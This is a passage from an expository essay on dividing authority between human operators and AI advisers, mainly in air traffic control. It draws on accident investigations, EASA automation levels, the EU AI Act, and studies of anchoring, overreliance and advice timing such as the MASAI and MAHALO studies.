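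Both aircraft carried the traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which is conventional software rather than AI. When two equipped aircraft are less than a minute apart, their systems coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other an instruction to descend. The German accident investigators reconstructed the last fifty seconds in their 2004 report.

| Seconds before collision | Event |
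|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller, who cannot see the TCAS commands, repeats his instruction |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports the TCAS descent, but the controller does not take it in |
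| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide, killing all 71 people on board |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the TCAS command was to climb, and the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The crew had no clear rule about which instruction to follow. The investigators found that international and company rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Tupolev's operations manual treated the controller's instructions as the main protection against collision, with TCAS as an additional aid.

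The aircraft would have missed each other if the Tupolev had descended as the controller instructed while the Boeing stayed level, or if both crews had followed TCAS. But a rule that always put the controller first would not have prevented this accident. He had not told the Boeing to change height, so its crew would still have followed TCAS down into the path of the descending Tupolev. TCAS had to take precedence because only TCAS was coordinating both aircraft.

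Seventeen months before the Überlingen collision, two Japan Airlines jets nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend against a TCAS command to climb. About 100 people were injured. The International Civil Aviation Organization changed its procedures in 2003, after Überlingen. Pilots must now follow a TCAS command even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once pilots report that they are following a TCAS command, the controller must not try to change their flight path until they report that the conflict is over.

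The rule takes authority away from the human controller at the moment of greatest danger because only seconds are left, his radar picture is older than the data on board, and he does not know what TCAS has told each crew. These reasons are all weaker when eight minutes are left. An organization that adds an AI adviser to a control room therefore needs a rule for each pair of sources that could disagree, and everyone who might receive conflicting instructions has to know that rule in advance.

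### Authority that changes with the workload

Authority can also move between the operator and the AI during a work shift. CODA (COntroller adaptive Digital Assistant) offers a detailed design for this. It is a project of the SESAR 3 Joint Undertaking, the European air traffic research partnership whose founding members include EUROCONTROL. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes three modes for the assistant, each with an explicit "authority contract". In Manual mode, it watches and informs. In Proactive-Light, it offers to take over a task and waits for the controller's approval. In Proactive-Strong, it takes over the task, notifies the controller at once and gives her a short time to veto.

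The mode depends on the traffic, the load of routine tasks and the controller's mental state, which the system estimates from physiological and behavioral signals. Each gets a score from 1 (low) to 3 (high) for the present and another for the near future, and the system takes a weighted average of the two. The highest of the three averages determines the mode.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that present and predicted traffic count equally, Proactive-Light starts at an average of 2, and Proactive-Strong starts at 2.5. If traffic is medium now and the system predicts it will be high soon, the average of the two is 2.5. If that lasts long enough, the assistant can move up to Proactive-Strong, but only if it also has a reliable reading of the controller's mental state. Otherwise, it can go no higher than Proactive-Light. The thresholds for moving back down are lower, so that the assistant does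 not keep switching between modes.

Because the formula sets the mode by the highest average, a high reading for mental state could raise the mode by itself. Veyrié and colleagues, however, describe that reading as supporting a change when traffic or task load also indicates one.

Proactive-Strong also has the drawback of giving the controller a veto when she is busiest and so least likely to use it. The design therefore limits what the assistant may take over. The assistant may handle a routine change of transponder code and help with a speed adjustment that smooths traffic flow. It may not touch a speed adjustment that keeps two aircraft apart, or any task for a flight in a suspected conflict. In the crossing example, the turn would remain the controller's decision in every mode. If she misses a chance to veto, the result should be a mishandled routine task that she can take back.

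Expert controllers helped shape the design in three workshops, but the paper reports no measurements of workload or performance, so it is unclear whether changing modes helps controllers or just gives them one more thing to monitor. In *Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems*, Pham, Ali and colleagues go further in principle and apply shifting roles to conflict resolution itself. They want whichever of the controller and the AI is more capable at a given moment to be in control, but they also want the controller to keep final authority. These aims conflict whenever the AI is more capable, and a working system would need a rule for that case.

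### How European aviation regulators divide authority

EASA's classification runs from Level 0 to Level 3. The table combines the agency's 2024 guidance with the summary EASA (2026) gave to aviation authorities meeting in Kuala Lumpur that September.

| Level | What the AI system does | Operator's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyzes information, with no direct interaction with an operator and no link to a decision | Does not arise |
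| 1A | Helps the operator gather and analyze information | Full |
| 1B | Helps her decide | Full |
| 2A, cooperation | Carries out decisions and actions under her direction | Full |
| 2B, collaboration | Makes and carries out some decisions under her supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, while she can override it for safety after an alert | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no operator involved | None |

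A system that advises a turn is at Level 1B if the controller reads the instruction out on the radio. If the software instead sends the turn to the cockpit once she accepts it, the system moves to Level 2A. Level 2A also covers a system that makes its own decisions, provided the controller can check every decision and intervene in every action.

Cooperation and collaboration differ in how the operator and the system divide the work. In cooperation, the division is fixed beforehand and the system helps the operator reach the operator's goal. In collaboration, the two share a goal, communicate about the situation and can redistribute tasks as it changes. EASA's example is a virtual copilot that can talk with the human pilot and agree on a new plan. At 2B, the system also gains some authority over decisions.

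The authority column describes what the operator is permitted to do, though she may not have time to do all of it. EASA assigns each system one fixed level based on the most it can ever do, so a system that only advises at night still gets the level set by what it may do at the morning peak.

Two recent proposals would extend this guidance. EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, on 10 November 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that the notice covers Levels 1 and 2, including human factors, and that a second notice in 2026 would fit the specifications into the rules for each branch of aviation. Those rules include the ones for air traffic management and controller licensing, according to EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. The other proposal,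 Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper, appeared on 3 June 2026 and was open for comment until 12 August. It addresses Level 3. EASA (2026) said when releasing the draft that the human at this level may be "either remotely present, or not present during the operation".

In its summary for the Kuala Lumpur conference, the agency asked for a "clear and workable human role", covering training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery, and warned that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggested that regulators ask applicants whether the role they expect of the operator is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations and, for advanced automation, who remains responsible for the decision.

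The first question is harder to answer. An applicant can answer the second by naming someone, but the first requires evidence that a person can do the job when things go wrong. The 2024 guidance already tells applicants to describe how the work is divided when the system is not performing as expected, which is when the operator's role matters most.

### The duty of human oversight in EU law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop the system. Another article requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training,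 authority and support.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as triage of emergency patients, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, a type of system already on the market may stay there without meeting them unless its design changes significantly. For high-risk systems meant for public authorities, the deadline is 2 August 2030, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

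The duty will apply to air traffic control only indirectly. The amended law leaves aviation's own regulators and procedures in place, but requires the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* sets out the seven articles of the civil aviation regulation that gained this requirement in 2026. A controller's right to effective oversight will therefore depend on rules such as those EASA is now drafting, and the AI Act sets no date for when they will apply.

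### Whether requiring a human decision protects anyone

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and government, doubts that such duties protect the public. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and compared what they expect of people with the evidence on how people use algorithmic advice. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight that the policies require. They follow bad advice, override good advice and often make the result worse. Requiring oversight can then do harm, because it reassures the public about a system that should not be in use and lets the agency and the vendor blame the person who made the final decision.

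In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France Flight 447. Public accounts attributed both to operator error, although the design of the automation had shaped what the operators could see and do.

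The same pattern appeared in Arizona in 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while the safety driver was looking at a phone. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

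In 2004, a man who had lost his wife and two children in the Überlingen collision killed the controller. Three years later, a Swiss court convicted four managers at Skyguide, the controller's employer, of negligent homicide and acquitted four other employees. Blame can therefore reach the people who set the staffing and the maintenance schedule, but here it did so only after the controller had been killed and investigators had documented those arrangements in detail.

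### What is known about the Minab strike

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 raised the same questions on a much larger scale. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026), Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, Maven, helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The pace averages one target every 86 seconds, but this does not measure how long anyone considered the school, because many teams may have worked in parallel and planners may have reviewed some targets long before the war.

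Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this strike, according to The Next Web (June 2026).

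The public record therefore indicates that a strike hit the school and that US forces were using Maven in the campaign. It does not establish whether the software proposed the school as a target, what the people who approved the strike saw, or how long they had to decide. If the intelligence was outdated, it could also have misled planners working without AI. The speed of the campaign may still have left people less chance to notice a problem, though the reports of ignored warnings suggest that somebody did.

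Amodei's statement that a human makes the final decision may well be accurate, but it does not establish whether that human could have recognized the error. Sharkey describes how people build a confident story from the evidence in front of them and overlook what is missing. A man firing a rifle may look like a hostile target until someone looks around and sees the wolf attacking his goats. An approver whose screen shows only the information that led to the recommendation would not see the wolf. Article 14 of the AI Act would not have helped, since the Act does not cover military systems.

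### Matching responsibility to what the operator could do

Defenders of oversight rules can reply that people do catch errors under the right conditions. In four of the clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analyzed, clinicians usually kept a right answer when the AI contradicted it. They had made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, unlike an operator who only approves recommendations. Green's evidence therefore counts most heavily against rules that require a person to be present without addressing that person's time, information or preparation. The text of Article 14 is stronger because it requires oversight to be effective, although it does not specify how anyone must prove that it is.

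Removing the person would not make the manufacturer or the employer answer for harm either, and it might leave nobody who clearly does. Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and that the public should be able to review both. EASA's question about whether the human role is realistic could serve the same purpose in aviation if regulators require trial results as the answer.

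In aviation, the principle of "just culture" also gives frontline staff some protection from becoming the crumple zone. Under this principle, which EU law on reporting safety incidents adopted in 2014, organizations should not punish staff for actions in keeping with their experience and training. Gross negligence and deliberate violations are not excused. The principle makes controllers more willing to report a bad advisory they accepted, but it does not bind criminal courts.

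The earlier example, in which a busy controller accepted a dangerous right turn based on stale speed data, shows how responsibility might be divided. The manufacturer should answer for a display that showed a comfortable miss distance without showing how old the speed data was. The controller's employer should answer for a workload that left no time for the checks its procedures assumed she would make. The regulator should answer for approving those procedures without evidence that controllers could follow them.

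The controller should answer for failing to look only if looking would have shown her the error in the time she had. Investigators can test this by giving other controllers the same traffic on the same display and counting how many notice the error.

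## Choosing when the operator sees the advice

Whether a controller notices a wrong advisory depends partly on when she sees it. She will probably start by checking the advisory if it is already on the screen when she first looks at the traffic, but if it appears after she has chosen a turn herself, she can compare it with her own choice. The same software can support both ways of working, and at least three others.

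Suppose the conflict between the eastbound and northbound aircraft is detected four minutes late. A ten-degree left turn still works, but each minute of delay reduces the separation by about a mile, and after two minutes the turn gives barely five miles. Assume, using invented times, that the controller needs 45 seconds to find a solution herself, 15 to check an advisory, 30 to resolve any disagreement with the advisory, and 25 for the radio call, the pilot's reply and the start of the turn. The table shows when the turn would begin under each arrangement and how close the two aircraft would then come.

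| Arrangement | What happens | Turn begins after | Closest approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice at once | She checks the advisory and accepts it, or rejects it and finds her own solution | 40 or 85 seconds | 6.4 or 5.6 miles |
| Operator first | She chooses a turn, then sees the advisory and agrees or disagrees | 85 or 115 seconds | 5.6 or 5.1 miles |
| Advice on request | She asks straight away, or works alone | 40 or 70 seconds | 6.4 or 5.9 miles |
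| Critic | She chooses a turn, and the software stays silent or objects | 70 or 100 seconds | 5.9 or 5.4 miles |
| Sorting | The software decides that a person must handle this conflict and passes it to her without advice | 70 seconds | 5.9 miles |

### Advice shown at once

Showing the advisory immediately is fast and can keep a controller from choosing a poor turn. The main risk is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

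*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) tested this on 30 airline pilots, who rerouted simulated flights around bad weather in the same four cases. Ten pilots sketched routes on a map while the software worked out fuel and arrival times. Another ten could also ask the software for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. The last ten had both tools, and the software also proposed a route as soon as each case began.

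For the third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the researchers chose weather that would make the software propose a poor route. The software treated the forecast as certain, so it sent the aircraft east through a gap between two severe thunderstorms that might well have closed, when a western route was better. The eastern route was chosen by one of the ten pilots who sketched, three of the ten who could ask for advice, and four of the ten who saw the advice at once.

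*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report by Smith, McCoy and colleagues on the experiment, states that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan, but this compares four pilots with one. If the design made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 30% of the time. The first case is stronger evidence that people tend to follow advice. In each group that could get routes from the software, nine of the ten pilots chose its route, compared with two of the ten who sketched their routes. The software's route was reasonable in that case, though most of the pilots who sketched preferred to stay farther from the storm.

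Nine of the ten pilots who saw the poor eastern route at once also worked out a route in another direction. Several rejected the western route because of moderate turbulence in its last third, then chose the eastern one without examining it as closely. One said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route to the one he had just chosen.

Layton and colleagues therefore considered "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. In the first case, sketching a route leg by leg had made pilots zoom in on the point where it passed closest to the storm, which led them to question the forecast. Pilots who looked at a finished route on a national map had nothing to prompt that question. *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997), a later paper that also covered 27 airline dispatchers, reported that an early recommendation influenced how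 people assessed the situation itself, as well as how they compared solutions.

The software's routes also prevented errors. In the second case, four of the ten sketchers went south around a storm and into headwinds, which took about eight minutes longer and used 3% more fuel. Three pilots in that group had never looked at the winds. Of the 20 pilots who could get routes from the software, 19 went north.

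With two minutes left, a controller who first sees "five degrees right" may check only that the display shows enough room. If the advisory came from stale speed data, the display will show enough room whether or not there is any. Layton and colleagues suggested that the software show the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot must compare them. A controller could similarly be shown one left turn and one right. But checking both would take longer, and the same stale data would distort both predictions.

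### Deciding before seeing the advice

If the operator has to decide before seeing the AI's advice, she has to look at the problem. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two other "cognitive forcing" designs, which are meant to make people think before they accept advice. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked which ingredient to replace, and with what, to cut carbohydrates without spoiling the flavor. Some participants answered first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's. Some had to click to see its suggestion, and others had to wait for it. The comparison groups either saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately or had no AI.

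Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and explanation at once. However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. On average, the designs helped people more if they scored high on "need for cognition", a measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Such interfaces may therefore provide the least benefit to the operators who are most inclined to accept advice without thinking.

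Operators can also rely too heavily on their own first judgment. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's findings agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They also found it less useful and, when they disagreed with it, were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. This fits the clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analyzed, in which doctors who decided first mostly kept their answers when they were wrong. Surprisingly, the radiologists who decided first took no longer, perhaps because they had to read the X-ray either way.

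In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) gave people logic puzzles and found that time pressure changed which kinds of assistance helped most. People who tended to overrely on the AI also used the assistance differently from the rest. In a 2025 follow-up, *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, the same group identified these people with a few test questions whose answers the researchers knew. Matching the form of assistance to each person then improved the joint performance of the person and the AI. An employer could do something similar with controllers in a simulator, though nobody knows whether people who overrely on AI in puzzles also do so when controlling traffic.

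*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, May 2026) reports on quiz contests between teams of people and AI agents. The 23 human players averaged three years of competitive experience. On one type of question, each team agreed on an answer, then saw two AIs' answers with their confidence and reasons, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers 81.7%. Choosing the correct AI answer whenever either AI gave one would have scored 77.6%.

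The teams gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI answer only 1.7% of the time, and failed to adopt a correct AI answer 3.9% of the time. But when one of the two AIs repeated the team's own wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the correct one 64.5% of the time. The players had already committed to their answer and took the AI's agreement as confirmation.

No team saw the AI's advice before making its own judgment, so the contests cannot show that deciding first produced the good results. In about half the cases, the team had no answer of its own or little confidence in it, so it had little to test the AI's advice against.

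In the two-minute conflict, having the controller decide before she sees the advice works if she and the software agree. If they disagree, the turn begins after 115 seconds, and the few seconds left will be gone if the pilot asks her to repeat the instruction. The arrangement therefore works worst in the disagreements it is meant to reveal. A designer could ask her for less, perhaps only "left, right or climb", which she might manage in ten seconds. That would still show whether she had a view before she saw the advisory, but I know of no trial that has tested this shorter answer in air traffic control.

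### Advice on request

An operator who has to ask for advice can look at the problem in her own way and turn to the software when she gets stuck. But asking does not protect her from anchoring. In the first flight-planning case, the pilots who asked for a route accepted it as often as those who saw one automatically. A controller who has not noticed a conflict will also not ask about it, so she needs a separate alert.

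*A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, by Brandt, Lachter and colleagues, describes a tool of this kind that NASA researchers built for ground staff who follow up to 30 flights at once. The operator selects the type of emergency and gets a ranked list of airports. If a passenger is ill, the software gives extra weight to flying time and nearby medical care. The operator can change the weights and run the search again.

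Six dispatchers and pilots tried the tool and rated it on a nine-point scale. They averaged 5.7, close to neutral, on whether they would rely on its recommendation without hesitation, and 8.0 on whether they would rely on it for a very hard task with little time. The sample is small, but the ratings suggest that operators who are careful about advice in normal conditions expect to rely on it in a two-minute conflict. A controller who asks for advice immediately gains 30 seconds over working alone, but takes on the same risk of anchoring as if the advisory had appeared automatically.

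Software can also help before there is anything to decide. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, had 32 professional pilots choose diversion airports in a flight simulator. One version of the software recommended airports once an emergency began. Another highlighted possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, throughout the flight, but made no recommendations. A third gave these hints during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency, and a fourth gave neither. Pilots decided faster when they had both hints and recommendations.

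The pilots' spoken comments show that the influence of a recommendation depends on the problem. After an engine failure, eight pilots who saw only recommendations considered the airports at the top of the list, and only two came up with others. With only hints, three considered the top of the list and six came up with their own options. In another scenario, Hamburg airport closed and the software recommended Hanover without accounting for the other flights that would also divert there. In that case, 31 of the 32 pilots thought of their own options. Some pilots also chose to ignore the recommendations until they had reached a decision, which gave them the benefit of deciding first without an interface that forced them to.

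For a controller, such hints might show which aircraft have old speed data and which directions are blocked by weather. She would then already know some of what she needs when she has two minutes to resolve a conflict.

### Software that criticizes the operator's plan

A critiquing system lets the operator do the work and comments only when it detects a possible mistake. The best-known test comes from hospital blood banks, where technologists identify antibodies in a patient's blood that could react against a transfusion. They test the blood against red cells with known properties and rule out antibodies one by one. A program called AIDA checked their reasoning as they worked and alerted them when a step looked wrong.

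*The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) compared technologists who had the program with others who had no computer support. Across four cases, those with AIDA misdiagnosed significantly less often (p < 0.000005). In one case, the program's knowledge was not fully adequate, yet its users still tended to do better than the control group, although the researchers called this only a trend. They published a full evaluation in 1999 as *Interactive Critiquing as a Form of Decision Support*.

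Guerlain and colleagues argued that users of a critic can recover from its faulty reasoning because they are doing the task themselves and so have a basis for judging its objections. This is plausible, and it matches the way sketching a route drew pilots' attention to the storm. But the control group had no computer support, so the comparison shows only that a critic is better than nothing, not that the same knowledge would have helped less as a recommendation.

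In the two-minute conflict, a critic takes none of the controller's time when it has no objection. If she enters a right turn by mistake, the critic can warn her before she speaks to the pilot. But if its speed data is stale, it might object to a sound left turn, and she would spend 30 seconds finding out that she had been right. After several such false alarms, she may stop reading its objections. Like advice on request, a critic can't help until she has noticed the conflict and made a plan.

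### Letting the software sort the cases

The other four arrangements assume that someone has time to look at every case. When there are too many cases, software can select the ones that need a person, or set how many people should look at each.

Sweden's MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested this on almost 106,000 women. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 to 10 the software also marked suspicious areas. If a tenth of mammograms score 10, every 100 mammograms need 110 readings instead of 200, which is 45% fewer.

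Radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the group with AI than in the group without it (61,248 versus 109,692), according to Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) in *The Lancet Digital Health*. They found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, while the false alarm rates were nearly the same, at 1.5% and 1.4%.

Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers does not prove that screening has improved. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next, are a better test of what screening missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the group screened with AI and 1.76 in the group screened without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This ruled out a rate more than 20% higher with AI, the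 limit the researchers had set in advance, but did not show that the rate was lower. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

This is the strongest evidence for any of the five arrangements, since it comes from a large randomized trial in ordinary clinical work. The trial did not separate the effects of sorting from those of marking, which is a form of advice shown at once, so the results apply only to the two together. A radiologist read every mammogram, so the results do not support leaving low-scoring cases to the software alone.

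A control room could copy the method in sectors that two controllers share. Both would look at the conflicts that the software scored as risky, and one would handle the rest. With two minutes left, they could look at the same time, so a second opinion would add little delay unless they disagreed. But if stale data led the software to wrongly predict a safe miss distance, it would also give the conflict a low score, and only one controller would check it even though the error made a second check necessary.

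People can do the sorting instead by deciding in advance when an AI may act without them. In the quiz contests that Gor and colleagues studied, an AI teammate could answer some questions on its own unless the team had muted it. One AI identified a figure in a "multi-colored top hat" as Willy Wonka, with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team muted the AI for the rest of the game.

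An AI's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether a team would let it answer. Teams also muted AIs more on topics where they were weak, such as music and spatial reasoning. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, and together they captured 79% of the gain available to someone who knew every answer in advance. But teams muted an AI too late in 73% of decisions, often after it had lost them points, and too early in 18%. A controller can't safely learn which conflicts to leave to the software by watching it make mistakes, as a quiz team can, so she would need its record on similar conflicts before her shift began.

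### Matching the arrangement to the task

The designer should first check whether the operator has time to decide before seeing the advice. This means adding up how long the operator needs to form a judgment, see the advice, settle a disagreement and act, with a margin for interruptions. If the total is more than the time available, the system should show the advice at once. For the two-minute conflict, deciding first takes up to 115 seconds and leaves almost no margin, so the controller should see the advisory immediately, along with the age of the data behind it. If the same conflict were detected eight minutes ahead, she could decide first and still have time to change her mind.

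When there is enough time, the choice depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose the AI is wrong in one case in 50. Having controllers decide before they see the advice raises the share of the AI's errors they catch from 30% to 60%, but also raises the share of good advisories they override from 2% to 6%. In 5,000 cases, they catch 30 more errors and wrongly override 196 more good advisories. Leaving aside the extra time, deciding first is worthwhile if a missed error does more than about 6.5 times as much harm as a wrong override. If the AI is wrong in only one case in 500, a missed error must do more than about 67 times as much harm.

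Deciding first therefore suits decisions where the AI still makes a fair number of errors and missing one could be disastrous. A critic is a better choice if operators usually solve the problem well on their own, because it rarely has to interrupt them. Advice on request is enough where a slow or slightly inefficient decision does little harm and the operator can tell when she needs help. Sorting makes sense when there are more cases than people can examine properly, provided a trial has checked what happens to low-scoring cases.

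One system can use more than one arrangement. A controller might make her own decision before seeing the advisory when a conflict is more than five minutes away, but see the advisory at once when it is closer. The display should show her how much time is left before the conflict, so she knows whether to expect an advisory or start working on a solution herself.

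## Designing advisories and explanations for when the two judge alike

An advisory will often match what the controller was about to do. For example, she plans to turn the northbound aircraft ten degrees left, and the software proposes the same turn. At other times, the software proposes a different action of similar merit. She might plan a five-degree turn for a shorter detour, while the software proposes ten degrees for more room. The choice is close because either turn keeps the aircraft safely apart.

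With a good system, a controller probably spends most of her working day on cases where she agrees with the advice or where the options are almost equally good, and these two kinds of case need different displays. If she already agrees, reading an explanation takes time and adds little, although her agreement is weaker evidence that the advice is right than it feels. If two turns are almost equally good, hesitating can reduce separation more than choosing the slightly worse one, because either turn gives less separation the later it begins.

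### Advice that matches the controller's own solution

Conformance is how closely an advisory matches the solution the operator would have chosen. Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, define "strategic conformance" more broadly to include a controller's reasoning as well as her solution. The difference matters when conditions change. Suppose one controller turns the northbound aircraft left because she always sends the later aircraft behind, and another does so because there is weather to the right. Software that learned only "turns aircraft left" would match both of them today. If the eastbound aircraft were the later one tomorrow, the first controller would turn it right, but the software would wrongly predict a left turn.

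The European research project MUFASA tested whether conformance makes controllers more willing to take advice. Controllers first solved conflicts by hand in a simulator. Later they received advisories that they believed came from automation, but some were disguised replays of their own solutions. Westin, Borst and colleagues report in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* that the 16 controllers accepted the replays more often than other advisories, agreed with them more and responded to them faster.

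Even so, TU Delft's *MUFASA 2* reports that controllers rejected 61 of the 256 replays, or 23.8%. Each was a solution the same controller had chosen a short time before. TU Delft suggested two possible reasons: controllers may solve the same conflict differently on different days, or they may dislike advice from any source, including a colleague. A manager who sees controllers reject a quarter of a system's advisories therefore can't conclude that the advice is bad or that the controllers are stubborn, because they might reject just as many from a perfect copy of themselves.

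In a follow-up, Westin and colleagues gave 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, a conflict between two aircraft on perpendicular tracks, much like the running example. Each controller solved it four times, with other scenarios in between. Their consistency depended on how the researchers described a solution. Six always moved the same aircraft, and seven always turned an aircraft to the right, but only three did both. When the researchers allowed for four kinds of pattern, ten controllers followed one of them every time, and the rest did so three times out of four.

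The follow-up also varied whether controllers were told that the advice came from a colleague or from automation. In questionnaires, they rated the human source more favorably, though only four experienced controllers provided full data for this comparison. Conformance had a small effect in the follow-up, so MUFASA's result may depend on the task and the participants.

### How software learns a controller's style

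To give personal advice, software needs examples of what each controller does. Westin and colleagues describe a method that starts from a solution space diagram, a picture around an aircraft that shows in red the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict. For the northbound aircraft at its present speed, the red band would run from about three degrees left to just under ten degrees right. Four minutes later, it would widen to about five degrees left and nearly nineteen right.

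The software stores each picture together with the turn the controller chose. A neural network then learns to predict the controller's choice from a new picture. In an early experiment with twelve novices, networks trained on one person's solutions predicted that person's choices better than networks trained on everyone's. The individual networks worked best for people who solved conflicts consistently.

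MAHALO, a later European project by several of the same researchers, tried this with working controllers. Each controller solved six scenarios six times, for a total of 36 conflicts. The network sorted the solutions by which aircraft the controller turned and by how much, mostly in five-degree steps. But 36 examples were too few for it to learn an individual's style reliably, so the researchers built synthetic personal models by looking for consistent patterns in how each controller had solved the same scenario. They had enough data to train a group model, which used 720 solutions in the Italian part of the study and 1,296 in the Swedish part.

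A "personal" advisory in MAHALO was based on six attempts at one conflict. A few controllers had solved it almost the same way each time, but most had varied the aircraft, the direction or the separation. The study can show how controllers respond to advice in roughly their own style, but not whether software can learn that style from a realistic amount of data.

### What MAHALO found in Italy and Sweden

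The researchers analyzed data from 32 controllers, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden, and excluded two others because of errors in their data. Four to six weeks after the first session, the controllers came back to supervise software that handled routine tasks, detected a conflict and proposed a new heading for one aircraft. They could accept the heading, adjust it slightly, turn the aircraft the other way or change its altitude instead. In Sweden they could also reject the advisory outright.

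The proposed heading came from the personal model, the group model or an optimized model, which was designed to keep aircraft apart with as little deviation as possible, regardless of the controllers' habits. The display had three levels of transparency. The first showed the proposed heading as a line, the second added the solution space diagram, and the third added text that included the software's target separation. Each controller saw all nine combinations in each of two scenarios, A and B, for a total of 18 runs.

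The kind of advisory affected how much controllers agreed with it, but no kind was best throughout.

| Country and scenario | Higher agreement | Lower agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, A | Optimized | Personal, group |
| Italy, B | Depended on the display | Depended on the display |
| Sweden, A | Personal, optimized | Group |
| Sweden, B | Personal, group | Optimized |

This is partly because "optimized" meant something different in each country. In Italy, the optimized advisory came 20 seconds into the scenario and was for a turn of about 15 degrees, with a target separation of around seven miles. In Sweden, it came after more than a minute and a half, with a target separation of about 10.5 miles.

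After each advisory, the controllers also rated how closely it resembled what they would have done, and these ratings make the results look less erratic. In Italy's scenario A, they rated the optimized advisory as more like their own solution than the supposedly personal one. They also changed it least, altering the separation by an average of 0.54 miles, against 1.62 for personal advisories. In both Swedish scenarios, they agreed more with the advisories they rated as more like their own. Perceived conformance therefore matched agreement in all three cases, even where the researchers' labels did not. But people who like an advisory may also say it is what they would have done, which weakens this evidence.

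The controllers met the same two conflicts nine times each because the researchers had only three hours with each controller. Some may have recognized the conflict after a few runs and answered from memory. Results from two conflicts also can't show how often controllers would welcome personal advice in ordinary traffic.

### Why showing more sometimes lowered acceptance

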